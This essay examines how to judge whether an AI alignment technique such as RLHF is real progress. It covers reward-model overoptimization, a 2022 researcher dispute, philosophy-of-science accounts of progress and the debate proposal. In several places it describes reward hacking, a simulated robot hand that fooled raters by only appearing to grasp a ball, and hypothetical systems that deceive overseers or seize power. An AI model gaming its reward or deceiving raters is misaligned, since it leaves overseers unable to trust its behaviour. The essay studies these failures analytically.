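# How to judge whether a safety technique is real progress in AI alignment

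## What is claimed when a technique is called alignment progress

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers or users intend, including in situations they did not test. Alignment differs from capability, which is what a system can do, whatever its aim. A coding model that writes excellent software but quietly disables the tests its user wanted it to pass is capable but, in that respect, poorly aligned.

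Researchers regularly publish techniques that make AI systems behave better by some measure, but people who accept the same experimental results still disagree about whether alignment has advanced. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* says that disagreements over which alignment work is valuable are very common, and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example. RLHF, the method that helped turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT, is a good test case because researchers have debated its value to alignment publicly and at length.

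### How RLHF works, and how it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the program to make high scores more likely. For the board game Go, the reward function is easy to write (one point for a win, none for a loss), but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written function with one that a network learns from people, in three steps.

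1. **Collect comparisons.** The model produces two or more outputs for the same task, and people mark the one they prefer.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second network learns to give each output a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which output people will choose. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds; a gap of 2 means about 88 percent.
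3. **Optimize against the reward model.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model until its outputs score highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model's behaviour.

In an early demonstration from 2017, researchers used about 900 human judgements to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which worked too, though the backflip was less elegant.

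Alignment researchers divide the problem of training by reward into two parts. Outer alignment is about whether the reward function rewards what people want. Inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues that aim rather than something else that happened to score well during training. The argument over RLHF has mostly been about outer alignment, where the standing difficulty is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize it.

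In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score, called the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, the true standard, which nobody can compute. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reinforcement learning as an optimizer strong enough to extract every available increase in reward from its environment, including increases that come from scoring well without doing the job. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This is called overoptimization. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check", a record of what tends to look good to raters, and warned that developers cannot run RLHF for long before the language model learns to game the reward model.

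In the discussion under Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), Sam Marks gave a toy example of how this can happen, which he built with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. A model mixes contributions from three modules, where A adds both truth and persuasiveness, B adds only truth, and C adds only persuasiveness. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1, so an output has truth αa + βb and persuasiveness αa + γc, where a, b and c are the strengths of the three contributions. Raters can measure only persuasiveness. At the start, more persuasive outputs are on average truer, because module A adds to both qualities. But if training can adjust the weights, and C is on average even slightly more persuasive than A, all the weight goes to C and average truth drops to zero. Marks doubted that this mechanism explains the overoptimization seen in practice, since that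 also appears when one only generates many outputs and keeps the best, which is safe in the toy model. The example still shows that a correlation in the starting data may not survive training.

The penalty for drifting is meant to limit such damage, but another commenter on Buck's post gave an example of its weakness. Suppose there are a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one sentence that the reward model wrongly scores at 100,000. Sampling at random and keeping only sentences that score above 99 would return the misscored sentence about once in 10,000 times. Training with a penalty of weight λ ideally multiplies each sentence's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. To keep the misscored sentence equally rare, λ has to be about 22,000, which makes a sentence scored 100 less than half a percent likelier than a sentence scored 0. A penalty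 strong enough to block the error therefore also blocks nearly all of the training's effect. Real reward models may not contain errors this extreme, but how far a model can safely be trained against one depends on how large its errors are and how easily training finds them.

A rival proposal called debate often comes up in arguments about RLHF. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that people can judge an argument between experts more reliably than they can answer the question themselves, and so can supervise systems that know more than they do.

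### The dispute of late 2022

Weeks after the release of ChatGPT, alignment researchers argued on a public forum about whether RLHF solves outer alignment. The person who raised the question thought RLHF solved most of it, perhaps 80 percent, and did not understand why opinions were so divided.

The bluntest critic denied that RLHF was an advance on outer alignment. The critic saw it as ordinary reinforcement learning in which a human presses a reward button, without the crucial specification of when to press it. Writers on alignment had used the same set-up for a decade to explain why the problem is hard. In one old thought experiment, an AI learns the concept of happiness from pictures of smiling people, and a sufficiently powerful version fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces because no training picture ruled them out. In another, a system earns its rewards honestly as long as its overseers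 can outwit it, then converts everything within reach into machinery for pressing the button. The critic added that animal trainers have always worked by reward, so human feedback is about the oldest idea in the field.

RLHF's defender answered that RLHF should be compared with the reward functions people had been using, and did not claim that it was novel. Those reward functions were scores in Go, StarCraft and Atari games and, in more open environments, bonuses for curiosity (seeking out what is unfamiliar) or empowerment (keeping many options open). Such rewards give bad results under heavy optimization wherever bad results are possible. Rewards learned from human feedback can be optimized further before they lead to outcomes nobody intended. If that is a key property of a reward function, RLHF counts as progress.

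This did not persuade the critic, who objected to the word "previous". People have long both written rewards by hand and given them in person, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had no earlier era to improve on. The critic did concede that getting RLHF to run on the largest modern models took real engineering, and was willing to call that work an advance in some sense. But the critic thought it had left the dynamics of the problem unchanged and had done obvious harm. The critic thought debate had a better claim. They did not expect it to solve a huge part of the problem, but could at least see what somebody might mean by calling it an advance.

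A researcher who worked on RLHF then disputed the critic's claim that raters glance at each item for a few seconds. The raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions with citations from the web, were mostly graduates who worked from a 17-page manual and had to pass a trial. They spent about ten minutes on each comparison, with the citations to help them. The researcher estimated that the difference between this and hurried crowd work accounted for roughly a third of the whole project's effort, or two thirds including the work on citations. The critic corrected "seconds" to "minutes" and kept the overall verdict. Keeping it seems a little hasty. If most of the labour goes into getting people to reward the right thing, then the research is happening in the part that the critic called blank, and one would have to judge it on its own results. Better raters may still help now and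 stop helping once systems exceed their abilities, as the critic expected.

### Three criteria and one threshold

The critic and the defender disagreed very little about facts. The critic judged progress by conceptual novelty, which requires an idea or an understanding that the field did not already have. RLHF does badly by that standard, and debate does better. The critic conceded that there had been feasibility engineering, the work that makes a known idea efficient and reliable enough to use on real systems, but gave it little weight. The defender judged progress by optimization tolerance, meaning how hard one can optimize a training signal before the results turn bad.

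Tolerance looks like the most objective of these, since it can in principle be measured, and researchers have since measured it in controlled settings. But how much a technique has gained still depends on the baseline, and the defender and the critic each have a reasonable one. The defender compares RLHF with the rewards people had already used to train systems, such as a hand-written game score or a curiosity bonus, and finds a large gain. The critic finds no gain, because the critic's baseline is an idea people already had, an imaginary human with a reward button, and on the critic's account that is what RLHF is.

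The defender suspected that the two of them could also agree that better versions of RLHF, and debate, would raise the tolerance further. They would then mainly disagree about whether the tolerance gets anywhere near the amount needed to automate most alignment research. Some developers had openly adopted a strategy that depends on this. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published a few months earlier, set the goal of building a system aligned well enough to help people solve all the other alignment problems. Under such a plan, RLHF only has to hold until the systems it trains can do the remaining research trustworthily, not against unlimited optimization, so every gain in tolerance that brings this point closer is clearly valuable. Somebody who thinks the requirement is orders of magnitude beyond anything RLHF could reach will see the same gain as close to worthless and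 look for new ideas instead. The dispute about novelty may therefore rest on a disagreement about how far RLHF's tolerance is from what the plan requires. In 2022 neither side gave a figure for either amount.

One participant offered the backflip as an alignment problem that RLHF had solved. The critic replied that in this sense every gain in capability solves an alignment problem; for example, making a model bigger solves the problem of impersonating Barack Obama. A technique could meet all three criteria (novelty, practicality and tolerance of heavy optimization) and still get its good results from making the system more capable.

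### Four claims inside one word

People who call a technique progress may be making different claims, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that the technique improves today's models, teaches researchers something, will still work on stronger models, or helps later work.

The claim that a technique improves today's models is the easiest to establish. Researchers can train a model with and without the technique and count how often people prefer each version's outputs, a test that RLHF passes.

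Researchers can learn a great deal from a technique that fails. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to wave about in front of it, which looked like a catch to the human evaluators. The training failed to teach grasping, but it was better evidence than the thought experiments that rewarding approval can produce the appearance of success, because anybody could watch it happen.

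Results on present models are much weaker evidence about stronger ones, because the weak point of RLHF is human judgment. If raters cannot tell whether an action is good, their feedback provides no information about its quality. If they are reliably mistaken, training favours actions that deceive them. Even flawless feedback would not be enough, because a system that behaved well only until it had a chance to seize power would get the same rewards as an honest one. These problems get worse as systems become more capable than their overseers.

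Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped RLHF, has mainly claimed that it helps later work. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* reports that in 2023 he called it a "basic solution", meant to make it easier to work on harder problems such as debate. The paper argues that RLHF instead underwent a "capabilities capture", in which its contribution to capability overtook its contribution to safety. Both could be true. RLHF may have helped later safety work even if most people used it for other purposes, but it is then harder to say that developing it was good for safety on balance.

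Conflating these claims misleads people even when everyone argues in good faith. Buck wrote the 2022 post to separate such questions, but the researcher davidad objected that it did not entirely avoid the problem. The post argued carefully that RLHF in its narrow form is not enough for alignment and that RLHF broadly understood is likely to be useful, but davidad considered neither claim very controversial. It gave no direct justification for the opinion that would guide people's work, that research on schemes with RLHF as a building block is promising. Davidad worried that readers would carry their confidence over from the well-argued answers to that one. Buck replied that people really do conflate the questions, and that some of the supposedly easy answers were controversial to some readers. A strong result on today's models can similarly make a claim about future models seem better supported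 than it is.

Someone who has to judge a new technique therefore needs to pin down which claim is on the table, and then to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What counts as progress in this case: more problems solved, better understanding, or a shorter distance to some goal?
2. Is the idea new, or did somebody make an old idea practical, and what was that work worth?
3. How much optimization does the technique withstand before it fails, and against which baseline?
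4. How much of the improvement would a general gain in capability have brought anyway?
5. Does the gain carry over to other failures, and to stronger models than the ones its developers tested?
6. When people traced earlier innovations back to their origins, how did they divide the credit between basic and applied work?
7. What did other fields accept as evidence that safety or reliability had improved?
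8. If the answers conflict, which of them should decide the verdict?

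## Choosing a notion of progress: accounts from the philosophy of science and technology

The critic and the defender of RLHF each relied on an unstated notion of progress. Philosophers of science have argued over such notions for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002, last revised 2024) begins from the point that "progress" is an evaluative term. Replacing one theory with another changes science, but the change is progress only if the new theory is better by some standard.

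Progress can be measured from a starting point or toward a goal. A traveller who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki measures the distance from Helsinki, while one who wants to reach San Francisco has to measure the distance that remains. Each distance determines the other only if there is a single road. The defender of RLHF compared it with the rewards that people had used before. Somebody who asks whether RLHF will hold up on systems that can outwit their raters is measuring progress toward a goal, and nobody knows what steps lead there. RLHF could be a large advance over Atari scores without bringing researchers any closer to a method for such systems.

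Most of the philosophical debate concerns cognitive progress, meaning improvement in theories or other representations of the world. This excludes better funding, better-trained scientists and better methods, so the debate fits awkwardly with a case like RLHF, which is a method.

### Five accounts of progress in science

The history of the atom shows that science can progress from one false theory to another, so "discovering the truth" is too simple an account of progress. John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible. J.J. Thomson found electrons inside them and supposed that they sat in a positively charged medium. Ernest Rutherford proposed that the positive charge was concentrated in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr that the electrons had fixed energy levels. All four theories are false, but hardly anyone would want to go back from Bohr's to Dalton's. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén uses this case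 in *Scientific Progress*, a survey of the debate, to motivate the idea that science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth, or gain in truthlikeness.

Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition cannot rank two false theories, which is exactly the comparison that the atom calls for. Ilkka Niiniluoto, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, developed a replacement that works with distances. One lists the possible complete answers to a question, sets a distance between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers, and scores a theory g against the true answer h*:

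Tr(g, h*) = 1 − (a·D_min + b·D_sum)

D_min is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer that the theory allows. D_sum is a normalized sum of the distances to all the answers it allows, so a theory is penalized for allowing answers far from the truth. The weights a and b reflect how much one cares about each. Here, learning something true can make a false theory worse. Suppose somebody believes there are either 9 or 20 planets, and then learns, correctly, that there are either 8 or 20. Together the two statements imply 20, which is further from the truth than the original belief.

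Miller objects that such scores depend on the language used to state the theories, so a step forward in one language can be a step back in another. Niiniluoto replies that one should compare only theories that answer the same question, after translating them into a common framework. This may be harder in a young field like alignment than in physics, because alignment researchers do not all agree that "outer" and "inner" alignment are a good way to divide the problem, and would not all list the same possible answers.

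Thomas Kuhn tried to explain scientific progress without appealing to truth. He held that a scientific revolution changes the concepts in which scientists state their theories, so nobody can compare the truth of theories from before and after it. Scientists can still compare how well the theories solve puzzles, though a new framework may drop some problems that the old one had solved. Larry Laudan proposed a kind of calculation for this comparison: the number and importance of the empirical problems a theory solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates. Laudan counts a problem as an anomaly if the theory fails to solve it and a rival solves it. Scientists weigh these problems by the standards of their own research tradition.

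Alexander Bird objects to Laudan's account with the case of Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of why it does so would solve a problem for Oresme, and Laudan would have to call this progress, even though goat's blood doesn't split diamonds. Laudan left truth out of his standard because he thought that nobody can check whether a theory is true and that people should be able to apply a standard of progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this requirement is too strict, since a goal can be rational without a mechanical test for it if there are reasonable indicators of getting nearer. Solved problems are also hard to count. The orbit of Mars may count as one solved problem or as infinitely many, one for every moment at which somebody might ask where Mars is.

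Bird, in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007), argued that progress is the accumulation of knowledge. To know something, scientists must believe it, it must be true, and they must have good grounds for it. Bird's main example is René Blondlot, who announced the discovery of "N-rays" based on unreliable observations. N-rays do not exist, but if they had, Blondlot would have been right by luck, and Bird thinks it would be wrong to call that progress. Rowbottom, in *What scientific progress is not* (2010), replied that unjustified beliefs may still be progressive, and that good grounds may matter only because they tend to lead to the truth.

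Bird's account has more trouble with the atom. Rutherford's theory was false, and nobody can know a false theory, so Bird has to explain what it added to knowledge. He answers that scientists came to know something true about the theory, namely that it was approximately true to a certain degree. Dellsén and Norton object in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem* that scientists hardly ever hold such beliefs, which would require a correct and well-grounded estimate of how close each theory is to the truth. Saying that scientists know the new theory is more accurate than the old one does not help much, because that can be true even when both are badly wrong. The defender's comparison of RLHF with earlier rewards has the same weakness.

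Dellsén's own account defines progress in terms of understanding rather than knowledge. *Understanding scientific progress* (Dellsén, 2021) defends a version in which understanding something means grasping a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it does and does not depend on. For an object of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, pulled a distance x from rest, a simple model gives the acceleration on release as −kx/m. Somebody who grasps this can tell that a heavier object would accelerate more slowly and that the object's volume makes no difference. Science progresses on a topic when public results allow people to improve such models.

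Scientists can have understanding without knowledge, or the reverse. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative, so it gave physicists understanding before they had knowledge. Conversely, scientists might establish that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks, and so know a fact that explains nothing. Bird objects to Dellsén's account that the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was plainly progress, though it did not reveal what anything depended on. A defender of the account could answer that the discovery gave physicists something to understand, and that the progress came when they understood it. How convincing this answer is depends on how willing one is to accept that Röntgen's discovery was not itself progress.

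Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, in which a series of theories shares a common core. Each new theory should keep the unrefuted content of the last one and make extra predictions, some of which should come true. The Newtonians' prediction that Halley's comet would return is a classic success. A programme is degenerating if its proponents only patch its theories after each surprise. Paul Feyerabend complained that this gives no usable advice, because a degenerating programme can always recover and Lakatos set no deadline. Lakatos accepted that people can rationally stay with such a programme, provided they don't deny its poor record. More recently, Peter Vickers has argued that novel predictions have historically been unreliable evidence. He would wait until at least 95 percent of the scientific community agrees on a claim, a test that very few claims about how to align advanced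 AI would pass.

### What constitutes progress and what promotes it

A technique such as RLHF is neither true nor false, so philosophers usually fit techniques into these accounts by distinguishing between constituting progress and promoting it. As Dellsén states it, a change constitutes progress if it is an improvement regardless of what follows from it. A change promotes progress if it is an improvement only because it causes later improvements or makes them more likely. For instance, a new concept that later lets someone state a better theory promotes progress without constituting any.

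A hypothetical case in Dellsén's *Scientific Progress, Understanding, and Knowledge* shows why the difference matters. A funder doubles the budget of evolutionary biology on condition that biologists abandon natural selection for intelligent design. If the money later led to a great deal of knowledge, anyone who counted every means to knowledge as progress would have to count accepting the deal as progress.

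The distinction does seem harsh on people who build things. In a 2025 draft, *on scientific progress*, Bakshi points out that about eighty of the hundred most cited scientific papers are about methods or techniques. The most cited paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution. Bakshi's best example is the Large Hadron Collider, which uses more than ten thousand superconducting magnets made of niobium and titanium. Physicists had long known how to make such magnets, so by Bakshi's account making these added nothing to knowledge, but without them nobody would have detected the Higgs boson in 2012.

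One could reply that the magnets promoted progress, but Bakshi objects that many things do. Robert E. Lee's defeat at Appomattox helped end a war, and peace allows more spending on education and research, which leads to discoveries. If promoting progress is enough for a development to count as scientific progress, then Lee's defeat counts, and if it is not enough, then Feynman diagrams, the sketches that made calculations in particle physics manageable, do not count either. Bird tries to separate the cases by asking whether a development connects directly to the aim of science, as X-ray crystallography does and a large grant does not. Bakshi finds "directly" either unhelpful or circular.

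This criticism of the definition seems right, but we can often tell the cases apart in practice. Crystallography is a way of finding out structures, while a grant can pay for almost anything, and we can roughly trace how many further steps each needs before somebody learns something. The difference is one of degree, which won't satisfy a philosopher who wants a boundary but is tolerable when judging a particular technique.

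Bakshi would count any improvement on the present state as progress, without reference to a final goal. A runner who managed 15 miles last week and 17 this week has progressed, whether or not they plan to run a marathon. This account would favour the defender of RLHF, but it suits alignment badly if safety depends on reaching a threshold. Someone who has to cross 26 miles of desert is not much safer for being able to walk 17 miles instead of 15, unless the training will eventually get them to 26.

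For RLHF, the distinction mostly affects what evidence one needs. Christiano's claim that RLHF helps later work is a claim that it promotes progress. To judge that claim, one would have to look at which later safety research used RLHF and guess what the same researchers would have done without it. No measurement of how well an assistant behaves could settle the question.

### When the aim is that something works

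Engineers, by contrast, judge their work by whether it does its job, and historians of technology have described progress by that standard. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, distinguished normal from radical design. In normal design, engineers know from the outset how that kind of device works and roughly what it looks like, and they try to make a better one. In radical design, they don't know how to arrange the parts and may not even know what principle to use.

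Most engineering is normal design, and Vincenti showed how much there is to learn in it. One of his cases is flush riveting, which sets rivets level with the skin of an aircraft to reduce drag. The idea was simple, but American manufacturers in the 1930s still had to work out the tools, tolerances and rivet shape, and they learned much of this on the shop floor.

Edward Constant's *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980) examines why anyone abandons a device that works. Around 1930 propeller aircraft were getting steadily faster, but aerodynamic theory implied that streamlined aircraft could approach the speed of sound, where propellers would lose efficiency. Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, a case in which the conventional system still works but science indicates that it will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different system would do much better. A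 few engineers, among them Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany, began work on jet engines while most of their colleagues kept improving existing engines.

In 1982, the economist Giovanni Dosi borrowed Kuhn's word "paradigm" to describe technology. A technological paradigm, in his sense, is a shared pattern for solving selected problems with selected principles and materials, and a trajectory is the course of improvement that engineers follow within it. The paradigm determines which trade-offs they try to improve, and so what they recognize as progress. Dosi also thought that paradigms have a powerful exclusion effect, because engineers and their organizations concentrate on some directions and become almost blind to others.

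### RLHF in 2022 under each account

| Account | Was RLHF progress by 2022? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Truthlikeness (Popper, Niiniluoto) | Somewhat | Researchers had a better answer to whether people can train modern systems on tasks with no scoring formula. Their answer for systems beyond human judgement may have been no closer to the truth. |
| Problem-solving (Kuhn, Laudan) | Yes | RLHF handled tasks that hand-written rewards could not, including helpful conversation. |
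| Knowledge (Bird) | Yes, about present models | Experiments gave good grounds for claims about what the training does to models that exist, and much weaker grounds for claims about stronger ones. |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | A little | Researchers learned how results depend on raters and on the penalty for drifting, but not much about why a trained network behaves as it does. |
| Novel predictions (Lakatos) | Doubtful | The most striking confirmed prediction belonged to the sceptics. |
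| Normal and radical design (Vincenti) | Yes, as normal design | The principle was old. Engineers found an arrangement that worked on the largest models. |
| Presumptive anomaly (Constant) | Yes, with a limit ahead | RLHF worked, while theory suggested that it would fail once systems exceeded their raters. |
| Technological paradigms (Dosi) | Yes, along one trajectory | Developers could make assistants more useful for a given amount of human labour, perhaps at the expense of other directions. |

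The verdict on novel predictions is doubtful because the successful prediction did not come from RLHF. Writers on alignment had long warned that training on human approval could produce only the appearance of success, and the simulated hand of 2017 confirmed this. The prediction is novel by one definition, Jarrett Leplin's, which requires that nobody used the fact in constructing the theory. But the credit belongs to the theory that distrusts human feedback, and RLHF was the apparatus that tested it. That credit is modest, because the warnings did not specify how capable a system had to be or how often the failure would occur, and so were far less precise than a prediction of a comet's return.

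Laudan's calculation seems too lenient on RLHF. By 2022 no rival had solved the problem of supervising systems beyond human judgement, and debate was still mostly a proposal. RLHF's failure to solve it was therefore not an anomaly in Laudan's sense, so the calculation leaves out what many alignment researchers regard as the central problem. Dellsén describes the account more broadly, so that important unsolved problems count against a theory whether or not a rival has solved them. The result then depends on how the problems are weighted. Mainstream machine learning researchers count a working assistant as a large achievement, while researchers in the tradition that produced the thought experiments about smiling faces and reward buttons give it very little weight. The critic's example of impersonating Barack Obama shows the same difficulty with counting problems as the orbit of Mars.

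Much of the dispute therefore depends on which account of progress one prefers, and neither side had to be mistaken about any experiment. The critic was close to the understanding account and counted only radical design as progress, while the defender was closer to Laudan or to an ordinary engineer.

But some disagreement would remain even if they agreed on an account. Niiniluoto separates real progress from estimated progress. Since nobody knows the true answer, one has to estimate a theory's truthlikeness by averaging over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability on the evidence e:

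ver(g | e) = Σ P(h_i | e) · Tr(g, h_i)

Suppose there are three possible answers to how capable a system can become before RLHF fails to keep it aligned: low, middle and high. Neighbouring answers are 0.5 apart, low and high are 1 apart, and an answer's truthlikeness is one minus its distance from the true answer. Suppose also that the field used to believe "low" and now believes "middle". A pessimist gives the three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so "low" has an expected truthlikeness of 0.8 and "middle" only 0.6. The pessimist concludes that the field has moved backwards. An optimist with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.45 for "low" and 0.75 for "middle", and concludes that the field has progressed. They share the same evidence and definition of progress, but disagree about how likely each answer is. Which answer is true is a matter of fact, but nobody could observe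 it in 2022.

### Whether alignment is a science or a technology

Alignment aims to make systems do what people intend, so it looks like a technology. A developer who built a reliably aligned system without understanding why it was aligned would have reached that goal, but would have difficulty confirming it.

One alignment researcher compares the task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Doctors could not collect data on it or test drugs against it. Scientists normally test claims against observations, while engineers try something, see how it fails and try again. Alignment researchers can do both with current systems. But the systems that worry them most do not exist, so they have to apply their results to those systems by analogy or extrapolation, and with a dangerous enough system they may have only one chance to get it right. The researcher still wants experiments, but argues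 that they are less authoritative here than usual, and that the field should also use every other way of producing knowledge it can find and be explicit about which one it is using.

Some of these ways come from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and what resources they need to do it. Researchers in that field often cannot solve a problem but can show that it is at least as hard as another one. If someone cannot run five kilometres, they cannot run a marathon either. Applied to RLHF, this reasoning makes failures more informative than successes. If raters cannot tell whether a simulated hand has grasped a ball, we should expect trouble on tasks whose results are harder to judge, but success with the ball would imply little about those tasks. The inference from failure assumes that the later problem is harder in the relevant respect. This is disputable,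 because a more capable model may also be better at working out what its raters meant.

Another borrowed device is the barrier, a result showing that a whole type of argument cannot settle a question. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals, is a barrier to the argument that a sufficiently capable system will do what people want because it will understand what they want. The thesis can keep researchers from relying on a bad argument when they cannot test its conclusion, even though it achieves nothing by a purely technological standard, since it does not make any system behave better.

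Much more capable systems have appeared since 2022, and researchers can now test some of what they could then only extrapolate. They still have to extrapolate to the next systems, because developers want to know about those before building them.

Presumptive anomaly is the idea from the history of technology that best fits this situation. Propellers kept improving for years after Whittle began work on the jet. The improvements were real, but no amount of them would have given propeller aircraft the speeds that jets later reached. RLHF could be in the same position. One large difference is that aerodynamicists had a tested theory of how air behaves and could measure the losses on fast-moving blades before any aircraft flew at such speeds. In 2022, the case that RLHF would eventually fail rested on thought experiments, toy models and a few small demonstrations, which gave reasons to expect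 a limit but no good way to locate it.

Alignment is therefore a technology that needs a science of its own, and the right account of progress depends on what somebody claims for a technique. If the claim is that it improves today's models, it only has to work, and novelty hardly matters. If the claim is that it helps later research, we have to ask what progress it promotes. A claim that it will keep working on stronger models is much more demanding. It requires something like understanding in Dellsén's sense, a model of what the good behaviour depends on, because otherwise there is little basis for predicting what will happen when conditions change. By 2022 RLHF had made many systems behave better but had contributed rather little of this understanding.

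## Telling a new idea from the work of making an old one practical

The critic in the 2022 exchange thought RLHF was an old idea that engineers had got running on large models. This view combines a claim about RLHF's history with a claim about its worth. The two claims need separate checks, because someone could agree that the idea was old and still think getting it to work was the important step.

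### Three tests for a new idea

Whether an idea is new depends on how specifically we describe it, so we have to settle on a description before judging its novelty. RLHF can fairly be described in three ways. The critic described it roughly as rewarding good behaviour, which people have done with animals since long before computers. A more specific description is fitting a reward function to human preferences, which researchers were doing by 2012. The most specific is doing this with deep neural networks while asking people about less than one percent of what the system does, which dates from 2017.

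Once the description is fixed, there are three things to ask:

1. Had anyone published the idea before, perhaps in another field and under another name?
2. Does it predict or explain something that earlier ideas did not?
3. Does it solve a problem that nobody could solve, and was the missing piece an idea rather than money or effort?

The condition about money matters because a problem can stay open for years when everybody knows the method and nobody can afford it.

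In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues acknowledged that others had considered the basic approach of RLHF before them. TAMER (W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, 2009) also learned a reward function from a human trainer, but on tasks simple enough for the program to learn quickly. Riad Akrour and colleagues had learned from preferences between whole attempts at a task, in settings with four degrees of freedom. Aaron Wilson and colleagues had compared short segments of behaviour, but used simulated rather than human feedback. The formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability comes from a 1952 statistical model and resembles the one used for chess ratings.

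Researchers did learn something about how RLHF behaves from the 2017 experiments. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and then stopped updating the reward model, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour and had captured only part of the true reward. Unexpectedly, the simulated robots did slightly better with 1,400 simulated comparisons than when they trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave them more guidance along the way. But nobody had derived these findings from the idea of learning a reward, so RLHF gets only modest credit for prediction or explanation.

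RLHF looks strongest when judged by what it solved. Akrour's tasks had four degrees of freedom and Christiano's had dozens, and nobody had trained such complex behaviour from human feedback before. But the obstacle had mostly been cost. Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody could pay people to score all of it. Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, so they and the critic more or less agreed about how novel the work was.

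### The same tests on debate

Debate also had predecessors, mostly in complexity theory, which studies the resources a computation needs. Complexity theorists had long asked how a weak verifier can check the claims of a much stronger prover. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that a verifier with little time can check any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. In 1997 Feige and Kilian studied two provers competing to convince such a verifier. Within alignment, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) relates debate to factored cognition and iterated amplification, two other proposals from 2018. In factored cognition, a person splits a hard task into manageable subtasks, while iterated amplification automates a person's judgement and then amplifies it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) added the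 proposal to train AI systems by having them compete before a human judge.

They supported it with an argument from complexity theory that also shows where RLHF belongs. They modeled the human judge as a fast procedure H, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. A judge who has to answer alone can handle only the questions that H(q) settles. If an AI system proposes an answer x and the judge only has to recognize a good one, the condition becomes ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that the judge accepts". RLHF belongs here, since people who could not program a backflip can recognize one. If a second system may then raise an objection y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the answer has to survive every possible objection. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question,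 the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob points to the false count, and Alice has to split it between 8–11 and 12–15. At least one of the new counts must also be false. Bob keeps pointing to a false count until Alice is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice starts with the right total and splits it correctly, Bob can't win. The debate takes four splits for 16 numbers and 200 for 2^200 numbers, while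 the best known way of counting the primes below 2^200 directly would take about 2^100 steps.

This explains how supervision might continue when people can no longer recognize a good answer, which earlier work on RLHF had not explained. Irving and colleagues were careful to call it an analogy. Human judges are less reliable than a formal procedure, and they may keep the beliefs they held before the debate.

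The main experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" involved no people. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to train a network to recognize a digit from a few pixels chosen at random. The network was right 59.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 48.2 percent with four. It then judged a debate between two players who could see the whole image. Each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could not fake a pixel but could choose misleading ones. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent with six pixels and 85.2 percent with four. If the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance, accuracy was only 74.4 and 59.7 percent. The theory explains this difference, since a commitment reduces the number of arguments that the debate has to cover. The result is encouraging about the structure of the game but provides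 very little evidence about whether people can judge arguments in ordinary language. The paper's only evidence on that question came from informal games in which human debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could reveal one pixel each. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie if the players knew the game.

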